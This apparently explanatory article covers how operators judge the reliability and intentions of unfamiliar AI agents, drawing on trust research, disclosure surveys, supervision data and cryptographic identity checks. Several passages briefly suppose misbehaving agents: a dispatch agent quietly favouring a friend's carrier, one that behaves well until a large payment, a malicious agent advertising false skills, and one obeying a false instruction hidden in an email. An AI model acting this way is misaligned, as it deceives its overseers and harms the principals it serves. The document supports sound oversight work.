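# Trusting an unfamiliar AI agent: how operators judge its reliability and intentions

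## What it means to trust an agent one does not know

An AI agent is a computer system that works towards a goal by repeatedly planning a step, carrying it out with software tools and observing the result. Organisations already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that decides whether and how far it may act, and is responsible for the result. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The operator and principal are often the same, but when another company sends an agent to negotiate, that company is the principal.

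Operators sometimes know very little about the agents they deal with. A company may buy an agent from a supplier that publishes almost nothing about it, build one on model files from the internet, or acquire one along with another business. An agent may also contact the operator unprompted, representing somebody the operator has never met. The operator must then decide how much to let the agent do. Research on trust is a reasonable place to start, though most of it is older than these systems.

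### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when that individual faces uncertainty and could come to harm. Engineers who study how people work with machines often use this definition, in which "agent" covers people as well as machines. An operator who was certain of the outcome, or had nothing to lose, would not need to trust the agent.

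Researchers on organisations tend to use another definition. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...", whether or not the first party can monitor or control the second. This definition describes a readiness to act on an expectation, rather than the expectation itself. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) includes both: a person forms an expectation about the system, weighs it against the perceived risk, and is then willing or unwilling to rely on the system. A driver can sincerely say that she trusts her navigation system and still take her usual road. Reserving the word "trust" for the expectation is more useful, since an operator can revise an expectation on new evidence without yet deciding anything.

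An operator relies on an agent when it lets the agent's output or action stand without doing or checking the work itself. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not guarantee it. Lee and See mention operators who trust a machine and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. Reliance can also occur with little or no trust. Mayer and colleagues observe that people cooperate with coworkers they distrust when a powerful manager would punish any betrayal, because the manager has removed most of the risk. An operator can likewise rely on an agent it barely trusts if it can easily undo whatever the agent does.

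What an operator needs to know about an agent also depends on how the operator relies on it. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small software fix written by an agent. If a developer reads the fix before accepting it, the main concerns are whether it is correct and whether it suits the surrounding code, but if the agent installs the same fix without review, the main concern is the damage an unnoticed mistake could do.

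An agent's trustworthiness is the set of properties that would justify trusting it, whether or not anyone does. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the agent's trustworthiness for the task at hand. According to Lee and See, overtrust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See add that good trust is also specific, meaning that it distinguishes one function of a system from another and changes when conditions change.

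Calibrated trust is useful, but it does not guarantee a good decision. The National Academies' *Trusting AI Teammates* (2022) cites conflicting experimental results on whether it improves joint performance. The report also notes that relying on a system that does a task worse than a person can still be sensible if it frees the person for something more important. Wisniewski and colleagues point out that someone may judge a system accurately and still decide badly because they misjudge what would happen without it.

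### Ability, integrity and benevolence

Earlier writers on trust between people had listed up to ten qualities that make a person trustworthy. Mayer and colleagues reduced them to three. Ability is the skill to get results within a particular domain. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable. Benevolence means wishing the trusting party well for reasons other than one's own profit.

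A person can have some of these qualities without the others. An employee might find a possible mentor who knows the company well and has an excellent reputation for fairness, and still hesitate to confess a mistake, because nothing suggests that the mentor would protect this employee in particular. A kind mentor who does not understand the company could do real harm. Ability is also specific to the task, so a fine analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Predictability is not enough for trust either, since staff stop bringing bad news to a boss who predictably punishes them for it.

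For an AI agent, ability becomes a matter of reliability. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), prepared by the Gradient Institute for Australia's AI Safety Institute, separates capability (succeeding under given conditions) from reliability (succeeding consistently over repeated trials). The operator of a working agent mostly needs reliability. Integrity and benevolence become matters of intention. Integrity concerns whether the agent keeps to acceptable rules when breaking them would serve its task, and benevolence concerns whose interests its actions serve.

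Lee and See wrote that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. They therefore recast the three qualities as performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). This is harder to apply to an agent based on a language model, because several parties may have shaped its purposes: the laboratory that trained the model, a firm that modified it, whoever wrote its instructions, and the present principal. The agent can also develop tendencies that none of them wanted. The operator therefore needs to find out both the aims of the people who made or now steer the agent and whether its behaviour tends consistently towards particular outcomes. Neither requires a view on whether the agent has a mind. Reid and colleagues likewise use words like "plan" and "collude" only to describe patterns of behaviour.

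Lee and See's scheme helps explain why the lack of a history is such a problem. People reason from one kind of evidence to another. Good performance suggests a sound process, and a known purpose gives some idea of how a system will perform. Trust based on only one kind of evidence tends to be more fragile than trust based on several. An operator facing an unfamiliar agent may have only its performance to go on, which is weak evidence about its intentions, since an agent that serves somebody else's interests can do its ordinary work very well. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) similarly distinguishes cyber-security, which deals with whether an agent is compromised, from research on computational trust, which deals with whether an uncompromised agent is competent.

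### The parts of an agent

An AI agent has several parts, and the operator may know some of them well and others not at all. The central part is the model, a large set of numerical weights produced by training, which on its own only turns inputs into outputs. Reid and colleagues divide the surrounding software into a harness and a scaffold. The harness repeatedly turns the model's outputs into actions and the results back into inputs, and it may hold the checkpoints at which a person must approve a step. The scaffold connects the model to tools and other modules. One can also include the instructions, which are standing text about the agent's job and its limits, and the memory, which holds notes from earlier work.

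An operator might know the exact version of the model but not know that a previous owner's instructions favour one supplier. The operator might have the harness's full source code but reach the model only through a provider's online service, where the provider can replace it. Tools often belong to outside companies, and memory can contain a false entry written months ago. A change to the model, instructions, harness, tools or memory can change the agent's behaviour, so a record of past work is evidence only about the combination that produced it.

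Pranav V and colleagues take up the computer scientist Ken Thompson's argument that someone who runs a program relies on the compilers and tools that produced it, and cannot inspect them by looking at the program. Similarly, someone who uses an AI agent relies on the training that produced its model, and cannot inspect that training even by examining every part of the agent.

### Four ways to meet an unfamiliar agent

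What the operator can examine depends a good deal on how the agent arrived.

| How the agent arrived | What the operator can inspect | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Bought from a supplier | Contract, documentation, the operator's own settings and instructions, any logs the product provides | Weights, most of the surrounding software, later changes by the supplier |
| Built on downloaded weights | The weight files and all the software, instructions and memory that the operator adds | Training data, training methods, alterations before the download |
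| Inherited with a business | Whatever the seller handed over: settings, instructions, memory, old logs | Reasons for past choices, undocumented changes, events outside the logs |
| Sent by an unknown counterparty | Its messages, its actions towards the operator, any credentials it presents | Nearly everything else |

A buyer at least has somebody to question and, if things go badly, to sue. But supplier and customer each see only their own part of the system. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Breeze, a HubSpot product that businesses use to configure their own agents. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and the customer cannot inspect the behaviour of the underlying model.

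Operators who download a model's weights have the most technical access and can run any test they like on the files, but nobody can read billions of numbers the way a programmer reads code. These operators also often get the least help, and may have no one to contact with questions.

Inheritance is unusual in that the new owner may have every file and still not know why the agent does what it does, because the staff who knew have left. The owner also has to establish chain of title, meaning that the seller had the right to pass on each part.

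An operator cannot inspect any part of a counterparty's agent. According to Reid and colleagues, a significant portion of agents on the open internet have no verifiable identity, so one that cheats can present itself as a different agent the next time. The four situations also overlap. For example, an inherited agent may well run on a model that the previous owner was renting.

### Three bases for trust

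Reid and colleagues identify three bases for trust between organisations once their agents begin to deal with each other. The first is provenance, where one organisation deploys every agent in the system and so knows the origin of each directly. The second is mediated trust, where several organisations agree to be bound by a shared framework of rules, such as a marketplace's. The third is behaviour, which is all an organisation can infer trustworthiness from in open environments, where the first two are unavailable.

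They think poorly of the third basis, behaviour, because it is easy to manipulate. They write that without dependable public infrastructure for issuing and checking identities and claims, nobody can reliably establish trustworthiness in the open. Cryptographic standards for such infrastructure exist, but there is no widely trusted body to run it. This is the judgement of analysts who reviewed the literature and consulted industry, not a measured result. It also concerns encounters between strangers in the open, where the other party can leave and return under a new name. An operator that has an agent on its own machines can test it repeatedly, which makes behaviour rather better evidence of trustworthiness.

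The scheme needs one adjustment for unfamiliar agents. It ties direct knowledge to control, which is fair for an organisation that built or chose its agents. But a company that inherits an agent has full control of it from the first day and may know almost nothing about it. In practice, the company is closer to someone meeting a stranger than to someone running a system they designed, except that it can open the agent's files and switch it off.

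A purchase falls in the middle. The contract provides some mediation, and the supplier can choose to share what it knows about the product's origin and testing.

### What developers disclose

Developers mostly choose not to disclose details about their agents, at least in public. Staufer and colleagues narrowed 95 candidate products to 30 prominent general-purpose agents and tried to fill in 45 fields of information for each, from the developer's legal identity to safety testing. They used only public material up to 31 December 2025 and ran no experiments. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries. Fewer than a quarter had replied by publication, and only four of the 30 had offered substantive comments.

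The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, a summary on the project's website, developers had disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself, beyond tests of the model alone, for four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

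The gaps are concentrated in safety, evaluation and social impact. The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields overall, about one in six, but for 135 of the 240 fields on these topics, more than half. For agents sold to businesses, the share on these topics was two thirds. Developers document what a product does far more readily than how it might fail. Inspecting the code is little help either, since 23 of the 30 products are fully closed source.

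The Index has less information for someone dealing with a counterparty's agent, and what it has is discouraging. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent tells people by default that they are dealing with an AI. Only ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed its web requests so that the receiving site could confirm where they came from.

Where a field is empty, the supplier may still have test results that it shows to customers under a confidentiality agreement, so a buyer should ask. The figures are also nine months old, and the market changes quickly. However, the selection favoured well-known products and large developers, which have more staff to write documentation and more people demanding it. An operator with an obscure agent should probably expect less documentation.

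### An inherited dispatch agent

In a hypothetical case, a freight company acquires a smaller firm and its dispatch agent, which books carriers and releases payments to them. The engineers who built the agent have left. One document gives the name of the base model, the general-purpose model they built it on. The log shows 400 bookings with no recorded error.

The company controls this agent but knows very little about it. The document describes only the model, and may be out of date or wrong. It does not show whether somebody later modified the model, or what the agent's instructions and memory contain. The company can read whatever text came with the agent, but nobody is left to explain it.

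The log is better evidence, and it bears on ability. It suggests that the agent can book carriers under the old firm's conditions, provided that someone there would have noticed and recorded an error. One can calculate how much confidence 400 clean bookings justify. But the log gives almost no evidence about the agent's intentions. If the agent had been steering the most profitable loads to a carrier that belonged to a friend of the former owner, the trucks would still have arrived, the payments would still have gone out, and the log could look the same.

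Meanwhile, the company still has freight to move. It has to decide separately whether the agent may keep making bookings and whether it may keep making payments, because a bad booking may cause a day's delay, but the company may never recover a payment sent to the wrong account.

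## How people judge an unfamiliar agent

The freight company's staff will have opinions about the dispatch agent before they have tested it. One manager may like automation, while another may have spent last year struggling with a supplier's chatbot. Psychologists have studied how people form such opinions and how much they revise them, and their results can help an operator anticipate its own mistakes in judging the agent.

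### Trust before any experience

In a 2015 review of research on trust in automation, Hoff and Bashir divided trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as how risky the task is and how busy the person is. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system and has seen it do.

Dispositional trust exists before a person has heard of the agent, and situational trust appears as soon as there is a job to give it. Some learned trust is also present at the start, because people already know something about the agent's maker or about similar systems. They don't yet have the most relevant part of learned trust, which comes from watching this particular agent work.

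People who generally trust automation tend to expect more of an unfamiliar AI. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, asked 240 American adults to rate their general trust in automation from 1 to 5 and to estimate how accurate an AI assistant would be at tasks they had not yet seen it attempt. Each extra point of trust went with an estimate about 8 percentage points higher. People who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire also started out more optimistic.

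People can form a first opinion from very little information. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) collected 938 survey responses from people who had only watched a short video about either facial recognition for the police or payment by face. The respondents could still rate the technology's competence and benevolence. The researchers treat the answer "I trust it completely" as a warning sign, much like complete distrust. They also caution that it is uncertain how far such attitudes carry over into behaviour.

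### What people go on at first contact

People who have no experience with an agent can rely on its reputation instead. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) cites surveys in which a robot's reputation affected how much people trusted it. But people may judge an unfamiliar agent by someone else's reputation. The freight company's one document names the base model, and a manager who recognises the name may expect the agent to match the quality of the laboratory that made the model, even though that laboratory had no part in building the agent.

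Appearance and physical presence also affect how people judge an agent. In an experiment that Wagner and colleagues describe, people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when the same instruction came over a video link. A software agent has no body, but people can still judge it by its writing style. Biswas and colleagues suggest that people who find a system good at writing fluent text may then expect its facts and plans to be reliable. Their experiment did not test fluency separately, but the worry is reasonable. Fluency is also a poor way to tell agents apart, because nearly every current language model writes well.

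People also judge an agent by the kind of thing they take it to be. Biswas and colleagues cite earlier research in which the metaphor used to describe an AI system changed what users expected of it and how they worked with it. Operators may therefore give the same software more latitude if its seller calls it a "senior dispatcher" than if the seller calls it a "booking script". An agent's category is some evidence of its reliability, since dispatch agents as a group have some typical error rate, but the seller chooses the label.

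Finally, people generalise from other AI systems. In one study that Biswas and colleagues cite, poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. In another, people who saw one AI behave harmfully came to distrust AI systems in general, and they generalised less when a human behaved harmfully. So the manager who fought with the chatbot may well distrust the dispatch agent, even if the two have nothing in common.

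### How experience changes the first opinion

Biswas and colleagues then studied what happens once people can watch the system work. Each of their 240 participants did three tasks with what appeared to be one AI assistant: finding grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers had scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. They varied the order of the tasks so that each came first, second and third equally often.

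Each task had ten rounds, for a total of 7,200. In every round, the participant either answered the question or let the AI answer. The participant then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated how likely the AI was to get the next one right. At the start of each task, participants said how much a single correct or incorrect answer would change their minds. The researchers used this to calculate how far each person's estimate should move under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

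Participants moved their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule required, typically raising them by about 5 points when it called for 10. That proportion ranged from 47% to 52%, depending on how the data were handled.

The participants also carried their opinions from one task to the next. If a person's estimate at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Some of this could come from people who rate everything highly. But when the researchers left people's beliefs out of the analysis, the assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task predicted the next starting estimate. Since the researchers had set that accuracy, at least part of the carry-over came from experience with the assistant.

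Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict. A system that does well on one task may be better than average on others, and someone with nothing else to go on could reasonably raise their estimate a little. But people carried over their impression of the assistant rather than its record, which is harder to defend. Once the researchers accounted for a participant's belief, the assistant's actual accuracy did not help predict where that participant would start the next task. Because these impressions lagged behind the evidence, people carried their earlier misjudgments into the next task.

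This is a problem for an operator whose agent is good at one job and new to another. Suppose one manager at the freight company has watched the agent make bookings and thinks it is right 95% of the time, while a colleague who has seen less of it would say 65%. If the experiment is a guide, the first manager will start out 9 to 12 points more confident about payments, although neither has seen the agent make one, and the difference will persist because people update slowly. The participants saw the correct answer within moments, whereas a misdirected payment might not be discovered for weeks. Low confidence can also carry over, so that an agent that writes clumsy emails is never given the scheduling it would have done well.

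The exact figures may not apply in other settings, since the participants were online volunteers doing everyday tasks for a bonus of at most £3. Biswas and colleagues recommend showing people how a system has performed on each kind of task and how many examples that figure is based on. An operator can do the same with little effort by keeping separate records for bookings and payments, and starting the payments record at zero.

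Participants acted on these beliefs, letting the AI answer more often when they thought it was accurate and less often when they were confident in their own ability. Staff who have just taken over unfamiliar work may therefore rely most on an inherited agent, although they are the least able to notice its mistakes.

### The evacuation robot

An experiment at Georgia Tech found a more extreme failure to learn from experience. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would follow a robot out of a building that seemed to be on fire. They expected that winning people's trust would take effort.

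Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment with 42 volunteers, most of them college students, who were not told its true purpose. A hidden researcher steered a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot," which led each volunteer to a conference room. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While the volunteer completed a survey and read a magazine article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. Outside the door, the robot, now lit up in red, pointed to an exit at the back of the building. The volunteers had come in through a different doorway, which was marked with exit signs.

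All 26 participants in the main comparison followed the robot, although half of them had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. Ubergizmo (2016), a technology news site, reported that there were originally 30 participants, of whom two stayed in the room and two were excluded from the analysis for unrelated reasons. By that count, 26 of 28 followed the robot.

Robinette and colleagues also ran smaller exploratory studies with robots that performed worse. In one, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another, the robot pointed during the emergency to a dark room with no visible exit. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute, people began to question the directions only when the robot made an obvious error during the emergency. Even then, most of the people it sent towards the dark room did not leave by the safe way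 they had come in.

Later work suggests that credulity may not fully explain the result. Wagner and colleagues, all three of whom had worked on the original study, reviewed experiments with more than 2,168 people over four years and called the overall picture complex. They point out that people who appear to trust the robot may simply see no alternative. Someone in a smoky corridor, for example, may not think of going back to the front door. The robot was also pointing to a real exit in the main comparison, and people could reasonably expect an emergency guide to be reliable about exits even if it is bad at finding conference rooms.

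The setting seems to matter a great deal. In an earlier experiment, Robinette and Wagner (2015), in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, gave people a navigation task with a robot guide and found that trust fell significantly after a single failure. Georgia Tech Research Institute likewise notes that people in simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Explanations can also make a difference. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, simulated an emergency in which the robot pointed one way and the crowd went another, and found that people were more likely to follow the robot if it gave an explanation. Still, Wagner (2024), in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, maintains that people tend to overtrust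 robots.

### When one error is enough

People can also be too quick to give up on a machine. In 2015 the psychologists Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described "algorithm aversion", people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Biswas and colleagues summarise this research as showing that a few visible errors can reduce trust more than the evidence justifies, and that people may then stop using an algorithm that is better than the alternative.

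Oddly, one robot kept its followers after getting lost, while an algorithm could lose its users over a few errors even though its record was better than theirs. No single experiment has varied everything that differs between the two cases, but a few differences probably explain much of the contrast.

The most important difference may be whether people see an alternative. A manager reading a forecast can always make her own, so dropping the algorithm feels easy, even if her own forecasts are worse. The people in the corridor had a few seconds and no plan. Time pressure also makes it harder to recall and weigh earlier mistakes. Another difference is whether the error happened in the task at hand. When an algorithm makes a bad forecast, it fails at the task it is used for. The robot got lost on an errand, and most people apparently did not count that against it as a guide to the exits, but they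 did react to blunders during the evacuation.

Both conditions can exist in one company. A dispatcher with a truck waiting and nobody free to call carriers is in a situation like the smoky corridor and will probably accept whatever the agent proposes. A director who sees one expensive mistake reported at the monthly meeting may want to switch the agent off without asking how many mistakes the human dispatchers made. The company would do better to decide beforehand what number and kind of errors should change the agent's permissions.

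### What experienced users do

Laboratory experiments last about an hour, but people work with agents for months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares newer and more experienced users of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. By default, users must approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. About 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval among users with fewer than 50 sessions, compared with over 40% among those with around 750.

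Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic attributes the difference to a change in how people supervise the agent. They have little reason to interrupt when they approve every step, but once they let the agent run, they have to step in when it goes wrong.

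If that is right, users may be calibrating their trust by learning what the agent does well, no longer checking that work, and watching the rest. Some evidence supports this. When people interrupted the agent, the most common reason (32% of cases) was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which suggests they were following the work. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. However, Anthropic used Claude to judge which tasks had succeeded.

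The same figures could come from habit. A person who has approved hundreds of harmless actions may turn off the prompts because they are tedious. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, a newsletter article, cites a 93% approval rate for permission prompts. The agent may nearly always propose something sensible, or people may have stopped reading. Reviewers' attention lapses often enough that we cannot rule out the second explanation. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasises that the rise in interruptions is also modest. Experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interrupting.

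Self-selection is another possible explanation. Anthropic compared accounts with different amounts of experience but did not report how the same people changed over time. Users who disliked the agent or had a bad accident with it probably left before their 750th session, so the remaining users would look more trusting even if nobody had changed their mind. Experienced users may also attempt harder work, which Anthropic mentions as a possible reason for the extra interruptions.

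Some of Anthropic's other data fits poorly with the idea that users calibrate their trust. Among businesses that connect their own software to its models, people had some involvement in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. A calibrated user would normally watch the harder work more closely. Anthropic correctly points out that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, but this means that people are deciding how much to check based on convenience.

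The study is good evidence that experienced users supervise differently, but weak evidence that they supervise well. Showing that their trust is well calibrated would require following the same people to see whether they approved more freely where the agent had been reliable and checked more closely after it failed. The study also covers a favourable case, because Claude Code has a known maker and software is easy to test before release. Anthropic expects the shift in supervision to be slower, or to look different, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. These users' growing confidence is therefore a poor model for an operator using an obscure payment agent.

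### When the judge is another agent

AI agents increasingly rely on other agents. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured this trust by how much an agent gives up to check its teammates. Chen measured only behaviour and makes no claim about what the models believe.

Chen put four agents in a simulated escape room. Each knew one part of a four-part password and started with four coins. In each round, an agent could pass, spend a coin to check the puzzle behind another part, or volunteer the full password. A correct password freed every surviving agent, and a wrong one eliminated the volunteer. If nobody volunteered, the game eliminated one agent at random. An agent that escaped kept its remaining coins as its score, so checking reduced its possible score, but volunteering a password with unchecked parts risked elimination. Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and the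 fourth followed a script that fixed when it would be right.

Some models check more than others regardless of what happens, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. If the model checked less when it had memory, Chen counted the difference as trust. The table shows the average number of checks per game.

| Model | No memory of earlier games | Teammate always right | Teammate wrong in the first game only |
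|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The four larger models cut their checking of a consistently reliable teammate by roughly 60 to 85%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's checking barely changed. GPT-5.4-mini checked somewhat less, but Chen's paper is inconsistent about whether that drop is statistically significant.

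After a single failure in the first game, most of the models checked more over the next ten reliable games than they did with a flawless teammate. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as often as if it had no history with the teammate. Chen concludes that trust recovers more slowly than it forms. This holds for most of the larger models, but Sonnet ended up checking no more than it did with a flawless teammate. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on the teammate that had failed, while the two Claude models checked the whole team, including agents that had never made a mistake.

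The timing of failures mattered as well as their number. When the teammate failed in the first two games, Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at that teammate's puzzle, compared with 24% when the two failures were four games apart. Chen takes this to mean that failures close together do more lasting damage. The pattern is not entirely consistent, since Opus aimed a smaller share of its checks at the teammate's puzzle when two failures were adjacent in the middle of the run than when they were separated.

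In general, models that checked less scored better, and 99% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. This is partly because the rules penalize delay severely. Frequent checking might work better in jobs where mistakes do much more harm than delays. The samples were also small, with five runs per model for the reliable teammate and ten for each pattern of failure, and the puzzles were simple arithmetic.

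Even so, the experiment matters to an operator who wants to use one agent to check another. If the freight company had a second agent verify the dispatch agent's payments and let it remember earlier results, the second agent might check fewer and fewer payments as the clean record grew. That would help a dispatch agent that behaved well only until a large payment came along. The company could avoid the problem by deciding in advance which payments the second agent must check.

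## Checking who the agent is and for whom it acts

Operators can check some facts about an unfamiliar agent, such as whom it represents, without relying on anyone's impression of it. Suppose the freight company gets a message from an AI agent that says it represents a furniture retailer, one of the company's customers, and asks for a truckload of sofas to go to a different warehouse. If the message is genuine, the company should redirect the truck, but if it comes from a thief, the company will lose the sofas by doing so. Cryptography can do much to establish whether the message is genuine before the company considers whether the agent is good at its job.

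### Four questions

The company needs to know which agent sent the message, who runs it, on whose behalf it acts, and what that principal has authorised it to do. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others, though people often treat them as one. The agent might be one of several hundred copies of a logistics product, run by a software firm on behalf of the retailer, which has authorised it to track deliveries but not to redirect them.

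*Indicio*, a Biometric Update report on a webinar by the identity company of that name, gives an example from air travel. A woman gives her household AI assistant the login for her frequent flyer account, and one night it redeems 120,000 of her miles. Her husband may have asked about a flight, or somebody may have hijacked the account. The airline knows only that somebody or something used her login.

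Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list "traceable identity" among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, in a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities. They recommend giving each agent a unique identifier that others can verify, and credentials that cover only stated actions, expire after a set time and cannot be transferred between agents. Anyone dealing with an agent could then check its identity, and investigators could work out afterwards which agent did what.

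### One verification, step by step

Most identity checks use a pair of keys, which are long numbers that a computer generates together. The agent's software signs messages with the private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the private key. The freight company could check the retailer's agent as follows.

1. The company sends the agent a random number that it has never used before. The agent signs this number together with its request. Because the number is new, a thief cannot get through by replaying an old message. Some systems skip this challenge and have the agent sign each request directly.
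2. The company finds the agent's public key, either in a certificate attached to the message or in a public directory, and checks the signature.
3. The company checks the credential, a signed statement in which an issuer links that key to the retailer. It has to confirm that it accepts this issuer, that the issuer's signature is valid, and that the credential names the same key that signed the request. It also checks that the credential has not expired and that nobody has revoked it.
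4. The company checks the delegated authority, meaning the retailer's signed permission for the agent to act. According to Biometric Update, the World Bank recommends that such a grant record the principal, who gave the permission, the agent, the permitted acts and their limits, the period of validity, the current status, and whether the agent may delegate further. If the retailer's grant covers only tracking, the company should refuse to redirect the truck, even though every earlier check succeeded.

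The third step can fail if the company accepts certificates from several partners, because one of them could issue a certificate in the retailer's name. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a system that prevents this by letting each organisation vouch only for its own agents.

### What a valid result proves

If every check succeeds, the company knows that the sender could use a particular private key, that an issuer linked this key to the retailer, and that somebody with the retailer's signing key approved this kind of request. The company then knows whom to hold responsible if the redirection turns out to be a mistake.

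A thief who has stolen the private key will pass the same checks until somebody notices and revokes the credential. An issuer may also have been careless about whom it gave credentials to. Even when the key and credential are sound, a valid signature is no evidence that the agent is competent or well-intentioned. The agent may have misread a spreadsheet or obeyed a false instruction hidden in an email.

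An agent can also pass every identity check while lying about its abilities. For example, *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a security analysis showing that a malicious agent could win most of the work in a group of agents by advertising false skills.

A valid signature also doesn't show which model is running. When Nguyen and Husain secretly replaced an agent's model, checks on keys and certificates caught none of the replacements because the agent still had the same ones. Catching them took a separate check of the model itself.

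### Four ways to present an identity

Agents can present themselves to others in several ways, and the methods differ in who stands behind the information.

| Method | How it works | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent card | The provider publishes a file with the agent's name, skills and address | Whether the description is true |
| Signed web request | The agent signs its requests, and the website checks them against a published key | Whom the agent acts for and what it may do |
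| Decentralised identifier with verifiable credentials | The agent's controller creates an identifier tied to a key pair, and issuers sign statements about the agent | Whether the issuers are reliable and their statements still current |
| Workload identity | The computing platform checks a running program and gives it a short-lived certificate | What the program will do and what it may do |

Agent2Agent, a protocol from Google, uses agent cards to help agents find and contact each other. An agent's provider writes its card and can sign it to show that nobody has altered it. But Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity*, a review of roughly 80 sources, that the protocol leaves decisions about identity and authorisation to other systems.

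Signed web requests are in commercial use, though ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the AI Agent Index that sent them. Bengio and colleagues report that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare verifies requests from signed agents. The signature lets a website distinguish the real ChatGPT agent from an imitation but does not identify the customer who sent the agent.

Decentralised identifiers do not depend on any one company, so an agent can keep its identifier when it moves between platforms. The World Wide Web Consortium has standardised the identifiers and the credentials, but their use for agents seems to be at an early stage. Xu and colleagues tested their system on a trial version of the Ethereum blockchain, where operations took seconds and cost less than a dollar. These results suggest that the method is affordable, but do not show that businesses have adopted it.

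Otsuka and colleagues consider workload identity the most mature option. Cloud companies already used it for ordinary software, and Google and Alibaba now offer identities for individual agents. Google ties each identity to the environment where the agent runs, so stolen credentials do not work elsewhere. But the certificate shows only that a recognised program is running.

Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. When several programs share a key, operators cannot tell from the records which one acted.

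The inherited dispatch agent may well have this problem. If it logs in to the payment system with a former engineer's password, for example, that engineer could still send payments that appear to come from the agent. The company should find and cancel every key and password the agent uses, then issue new ones. It can do this on the first day, before judging the agent's reliability.

### Where the standards stand

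Standards bodies have finished some of the standards for identifying agents. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has published the one that ChatGPT agent uses to sign its requests. The IETF's formats for workload credentials were still drafts when Nguyen and Husain built their system on them in 2026. According to Otsuka and colleagues, a broader IETF proposal for agents was only an individual submission in April, and its security sections were still unwritten.

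In February 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the American standards agency, launched an initiative on standards for agents. NIST's cybersecurity centre had also published a concept paper on agent identity, but by April it had not told organisations how to put the ideas into practice. China's internet regulator has proposed a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates.

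Delegation through several agents is one of the hardest remaining problems. OAuth 2.0, the standard behind many "log in with Google" buttons, works well when a person authorises one program. But an agent may pass part of its job to a second agent, which may pass part to a third. Each agent should receive no more authority than the one before it. Otsuka and colleagues found no standard in use for verifying the whole chain.

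### A simulation of identity checks

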